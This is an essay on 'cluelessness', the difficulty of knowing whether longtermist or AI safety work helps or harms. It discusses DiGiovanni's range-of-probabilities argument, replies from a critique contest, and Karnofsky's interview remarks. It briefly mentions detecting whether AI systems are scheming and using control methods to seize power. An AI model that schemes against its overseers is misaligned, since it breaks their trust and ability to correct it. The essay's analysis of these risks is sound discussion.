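*Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* warns that an AI safety project can have users, citations and funding and still be making things worse. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, explains how this could happen. Researchers who try to detect whether an AI system is scheming might draw people away from an approach that would have worked. Or their method might work well enough to convince everyone that the problem is solved when it isn't. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that a small group might use the method to control an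 AI system and seize power, and Karnofsky agreed. The researchers could get excellent laboratory results in all three cases.

### Effects that cancel and effects that don't

Almost everything people do has effects they can't foresee. *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* (Friederich, 2025) quotes an example from the philosopher Hilary Greaves. If you help an old lady across the road, you delay other people's journeys by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and the delay may change which child they have. That child will affect other people, who will affect others, for thousands of years.

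Greaves doesn't think these effects actually balance out, since one of the children might become a tyrant. But you have no more reason to expect a tyrant if you help than if you walk on. The possibilities cancel when you compare the two options, so you can decide by the effects you foresee. Greaves calls this situation simple cluelessness.

In complex cluelessness, people have some reasons to think an action's unforeseen effects would be better than the alternative's, other reasons to think they would be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Greaves's example is a bednet that saves a child's life. Suppose saving children makes the population larger. There are reasonable arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad, and this effect could be bigger than the benefit to the child.

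Friederich thinks donors can largely answer this worry. He distinguishes effects that depend on many coincidences from effects that would happen in a wide range of circumstances. A light switch turns on a lamp whatever the weather, but helping the old lady leads to a particular child being born only if countless other things also happen. A bednet might save a boy who grows up to be a brutal military leader, but in his view that outcome depends on so many coincidences that the donor can ignore it.

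People can study the effects that don't depend on coincidence. GiveWell has considered whether giving out nets makes mosquitoes more resistant to insecticide, puts local net sellers out of business, leads to unequal treatment within communities or takes skilled workers away from more urgent jobs. It concluded that none of these was likely to outweigh the benefits. On overpopulation, Friederich points out that in the 1960s writers such as Paul Ehrlich predicted ecological collapse, but life expectancy, child mortality and extreme poverty have improved significantly since then.

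This is a good answer for effects that appear within a few decades, but it is less convincing for effects that last for centuries, which Greaves thinks probably matter more. If a larger population slightly raised or lowered the chance of human extinction, no study of bednets would detect the change.

Greaves's own response is to choose work, such as reducing the risk of extinction, for its long-term effects from the start. Friederich objects that this work is even more likely to backfire in ways nobody can check. For example, researchers might develop a way to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Governments that saw this as an option might cut emissions less, and the planet could end up warmer. Researchers can examine a bednet charity's past record, but even a small trial of the spraying might weaken governments' resolve to cut emissions.

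He gives other examples. A country that reduces its nuclear arsenal can no longer retaliate as strongly, which may tempt an enemy to strike first. Scientists who modify viruses to prepare for pandemics may cause one through a laboratory leak. A safety-minded company that competes to lead AI development may cause powerful AI to arrive before anyone knows how to make it safe.

### The argument from unawareness

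People also can't weigh possibilities that nobody has thought of. Somebody in 1850 who wanted to improve the twenty-first century could not have considered how their work would affect the risk of nuclear war. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, builds an argument on this problem. He is a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that tries to prevent AI from causing suffering on a vast scale. His argument concerns impartial altruism, the aim of doing the most good for everyone, wherever and whenever they live. It runs roughly like this:

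1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, you need reason to expect that its total consequences are better.
2. You have not thought of some of the possibilities that matter, and you can describe others only vaguely, such as "AI takes over". Any single expected value would therefore be arbitrary, and you should use a range.
3. Intuition can't narrow the range enough, because nobody has a record of successfully predicting total consequences. People who have tried to work out what does the most good have repeatedly found new considerations that made good work look harmful, or the reverse.
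4. For any two actions, some reasonable ways of filling in the details favour one and some favour the other.
5. Impartial altruism therefore gives you no reason to prefer any action to any other, including doing nothing.

Suppose a project could prevent a catastrophe or cause one, and either would make a difference of 1,000 units. You think any probability from 1% to 3% is reasonable for preventing one, and any from 0.5% to 2.5% for causing one. The project's expected value then ranges from (0.01 − 0.025) × 1,000 = −15 to (0.03 − 0.005) × 1,000 = +25. Doing nothing has a value of 0, which is inside this range, so neither option is better on every reasonable estimate.

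DiGiovanni means that your evidence doesn't single out any number in the range, not that the right number is there and you could find it by thinking harder. This differs from a tie, in which a guaranteed bonus of 5 units would make the project better than doing nothing. Here, the bonus only moves the range to between −10 and +30, which still includes 0. Similarly, a free lunch at the nursing college won't settle the question for someone who can't decide whether to become a nurse or a carpenter.

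The project is 5 units better with the bonus than without it, whatever the probabilities are. DiGiovanni accepts that people could compare options in artificial cases like this, but he thinks real choices are never so simple. In practice, the bonus would have unforeseen effects too.

He doesn't conclude that nothing people do matters. Someone who can't say which action is best for the universe can still have good reasons to be honest or compassionate.

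### Can people do better than a range?

Some critics reply that the unknown effects should cancel, as they do when you help the old lady. DiGiovanni answers that finding a new possibility should change what you think about those you haven't found. If you discover a way your project could backfire, you have some reason to suspect that there are others like it, so you can no longer expect the unknown effects to cancel.

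Other critics defend precise probabilities. They point out that people have to choose something, and that discomfort with picking a number doesn't show that all numbers are equally good. One critic argued to DiGiovanni that there may be a best-supported probability even if nobody can describe how to find it. DiGiovanni replied that he had already counted reasons that are hard to put into words, and that they still didn't favour one number over another. Neither seems able to persuade the other, since both are reporting what their reasons seem to support.

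There is also a practical argument for precision. Suppose you have the project with the bonus of 5, and someone offers to swap it for doing nothing. You think neither is better, so you might agree. They then offer to swap doing nothing for the project without the bonus, and you might agree again. You have lost 5 units for certain. With a single expected value for each option, you would never prefer both swaps. DiGiovanni answers that the argument assumes, roughly, that you should ignore your earlier choices when you make a new one, and he finds this principle less plausible than his own premises. If you remember what you gave up, you can refuse the second swap.

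Another objection is that the argument would make us clueless about ordinary decisions too. Someone opening a bakery can't list everything that might go wrong, but we don't usually call her clueless about whether to open it. DiGiovanni says the difference is one of degree. People understand bakeries fairly well, and many bakers have succeeded before her. He thinks predictions about the whole future depend much more on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details.

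The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how wide the range is. If you could show that the project had at most a 0.9% chance of causing a catastrophe, its expected value would be between +1 and +25. The project would then be better than doing nothing on every reasonable estimate, even without exact probabilities. A supporter of a particular project can answer DiGiovanni by defending a limit like this, but the limit would have to account for ways of causing harm that nobody has thought of yet.

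*Results Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (Aldred, August 2026) announced the winners of a contest that drew 76 essays replying to DiGiovanni's argument. The winning essay accepts using ranges but argues that they still rule out some options. Suppose two sets of probabilities are reasonable. Option A is worth +10 on the first and −10 on the second, option B is the reverse, and option C is worth −1 on both. Neither A nor B beats C on both sets. But tossing a coin to choose between A and B has an expected value of 0 on both, which is better than C, so you have an impartial reason not to choose C.

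One judge liked the argument but thought it gave people little help choosing among the remaining options. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be the best choice under one set of probabilities and a terrible choice under another set that favours leaving to campaign for a pause.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objects that a single set of probabilities can overturn a preference that holds under all the others. He would let preferences come in degrees. One of his measures divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. The project whose range is −15 to +25 has a midpoint of 5 and a half-width of 20, so it scores 5/20, or 0.25, against doing nothing.

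However, this score depends on where you put the ends of the range. If you allowed the chance of causing a catastrophe to be as high as 4.5% instead of 2.5%, the range would run from −35 to +25 and the score would be about −0.17. DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can place the ends well enough to know whether the score is even positive.

The judges said the essays had not significantly changed their minds. This is weak evidence against the replies, because one judge was DiGiovanni and another, Jesse Clifton, had already changed jobs over similar arguments.

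If nobody can say whether funding a project is better or worse than doing nothing, that uncertainty doesn't favour abstaining either. A donor who gives to bednets instead of AI work because she wants to be sure of doing good faces the same uncertainty. Karnofsky says that if you judge bednets by their effects on all future generations, the odds that they do good are also very close to even.

### What Karnofsky and Clifton said

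In the 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, Wiblin asked Karnofsky how confident people could be that a well-defined AI project would help. Wiblin suggested a 60% chance that it was positive and a 40% chance that it was neutral or harmful, or perhaps closer to 51 to 49. Karnofsky answered, "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49." He expected the odds to look like "50+ε%", barely above even, as people learned of more considerations.

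*Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* reports this as Karnofsky thinking "there's a 49% chance his actions are making things worse", but he gave no such figure. In Wiblin's question, the smaller number included projects that make no difference, and Wiblin thought making no difference was by far the most likely result for almost all such work. Karnofsky was also talking about attempts to improve the future over billions of years, and said he would probably agree that 60 to 40 was more reasonable for narrower aims.

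The post quotes him in a footnote and is right that he is very unsure. He also said that most things that touch AI policy have close to a 50% chance of being negative, and that most AI work affects policy in some way. He accepts that his own overall impact may turn out to be negative. He still thinks AI is probably the most important problem to work on, though not by a huge factor, because the direction of the effect is so uncertain.

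Wiblin found it strange that doubling all the work on AI safety would be only 51% likely to help. Karnofsky agreed that the odds were probably better than that, because individual errors partly average out. If 10,000 independent projects each have a 51% chance of doing 1 unit of good and a 49% chance of doing 1 unit of harm, together they have about a 98% chance of doing good overall. But if one shared mistake decides whether they all help or all harm, the chance stays at 51% however many projects there are. A field whose members read the same papers and apply to the same funders could easily share a mistake.

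Clifton responded differently to his doubts, stepping down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk in January 2025. In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (2025), he explains that he had become increasingly convinced that "we are clueless about the sign" of work to reduce the risk of vast suffering. He thought the same was plausibly true of work to improve total welfare in general.

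The organisation's other conceptual researchers, including DiGiovanni, had come to a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. Clifton's successors took the arguments seriously and decided the work should continue. The Center on Long-Term Risk later set out to raise $400,000 for its 2026 budget. Clifton stayed part-time to help with the transition and began leading animal welfare grantmaking at another organisation, where he also helped with AI-related grants. He thought animal welfare work fitted his overall moral views better, but he wasn't confident it avoided the same problem.

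### Choosing without knowing the direction

People who are unsure whether their work will help or harm in the long run can aim for a narrower goal, such as doing good over the next few decades. Wiblin thought that work on AI alignment and security had perhaps 60 to 40 odds of looking worthwhile in 20 to 50 years. A shorter horizon leaves less time for surprises and makes some feedback possible. But people who adopt it are ignoring the later effects without having shown that they are good, and are giving up the enormous stakes that draw many people to AI work. Karnofsky suggests that people who want a small but reliable benefit should consider global poverty or farm animal welfare.

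The direction of an effect can be uncertain even over a few years. Limiting powerful AI to a few developers may make it easier to keep AI systems under control, but it may also make it easier for a few people to seize power. Karnofsky and Wiblin take both dangers seriously, and measures against one often worsen the other.

Reversible steps limit the damage from a mistake, but only if somebody notices it. A council that closes a street to cars for a month can count the traffic on nearby roads and reopen the street if they are jammed, but a funder that supports a research agenda for five years may end up with no better idea of whether to stop. Keeping options open can also do harm. Karnofsky points out that if you give a government a new power so that it can decide later how to use it, a future government with different aims may use that power badly.

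Research can be particularly valuable when the direction of the effect is unknown. A project that is equally likely to do 20 units of good or 20 units of harm does no net good on average. If you could find out which it would do, and went ahead only if it was good, you would do 10 units of good on average. With a study that was right three times out of four, you would do 5 on average, but it is hard to check how often studies of the distant future are right.

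DiGiovanni suggests testing forecasting methods across fields that differ in how often people have discovered important new considerations. If a method kept working in fields with frequent surprises, people would have more reason to trust it on AI. But research also has side effects, and Friederich notes that drawing attention to a neglected danger may give ideas to people who want to cause harm.

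Finally, people can set aside the effects they are clueless about and decide based on the rest. Philosophers call this bracketing. A donor who brackets would count the children that bednets save and ignore any effect on the population in a thousand years. According to DiGiovanni, this arguably favours causes with near-term benefits.

Deciding how to group the effects is difficult. A donation to a bednet charity might help some people in the distant future and harm others. If you set aside the distant future as a whole, only the benefit to the children saved counts, so you should donate. But if you consider future people one at a time, you may find some who would exist only if the donation had led to something terrible. You have reason to think the donation is bad for them, so you can't set them aside. Other future people would clearly benefit, so you again have to weigh the two groups against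 each other.

DiGiovanni admits that bracketing seems quite compelling when he thinks about his own family. He can't predict how sparing a loved one needless pain today will affect the rest of their life, but that hardly seems a reason not to do it. A donor may feel the same about helping a stranger's child who has malaria.

Bracketing wouldn't rule out work on AI either, since an AI catastrophe could kill people who are alive now. But a donor who set aside the distant future would have to compare work to prevent such a catastrophe with bednets by how many people alive now each was likely to save.
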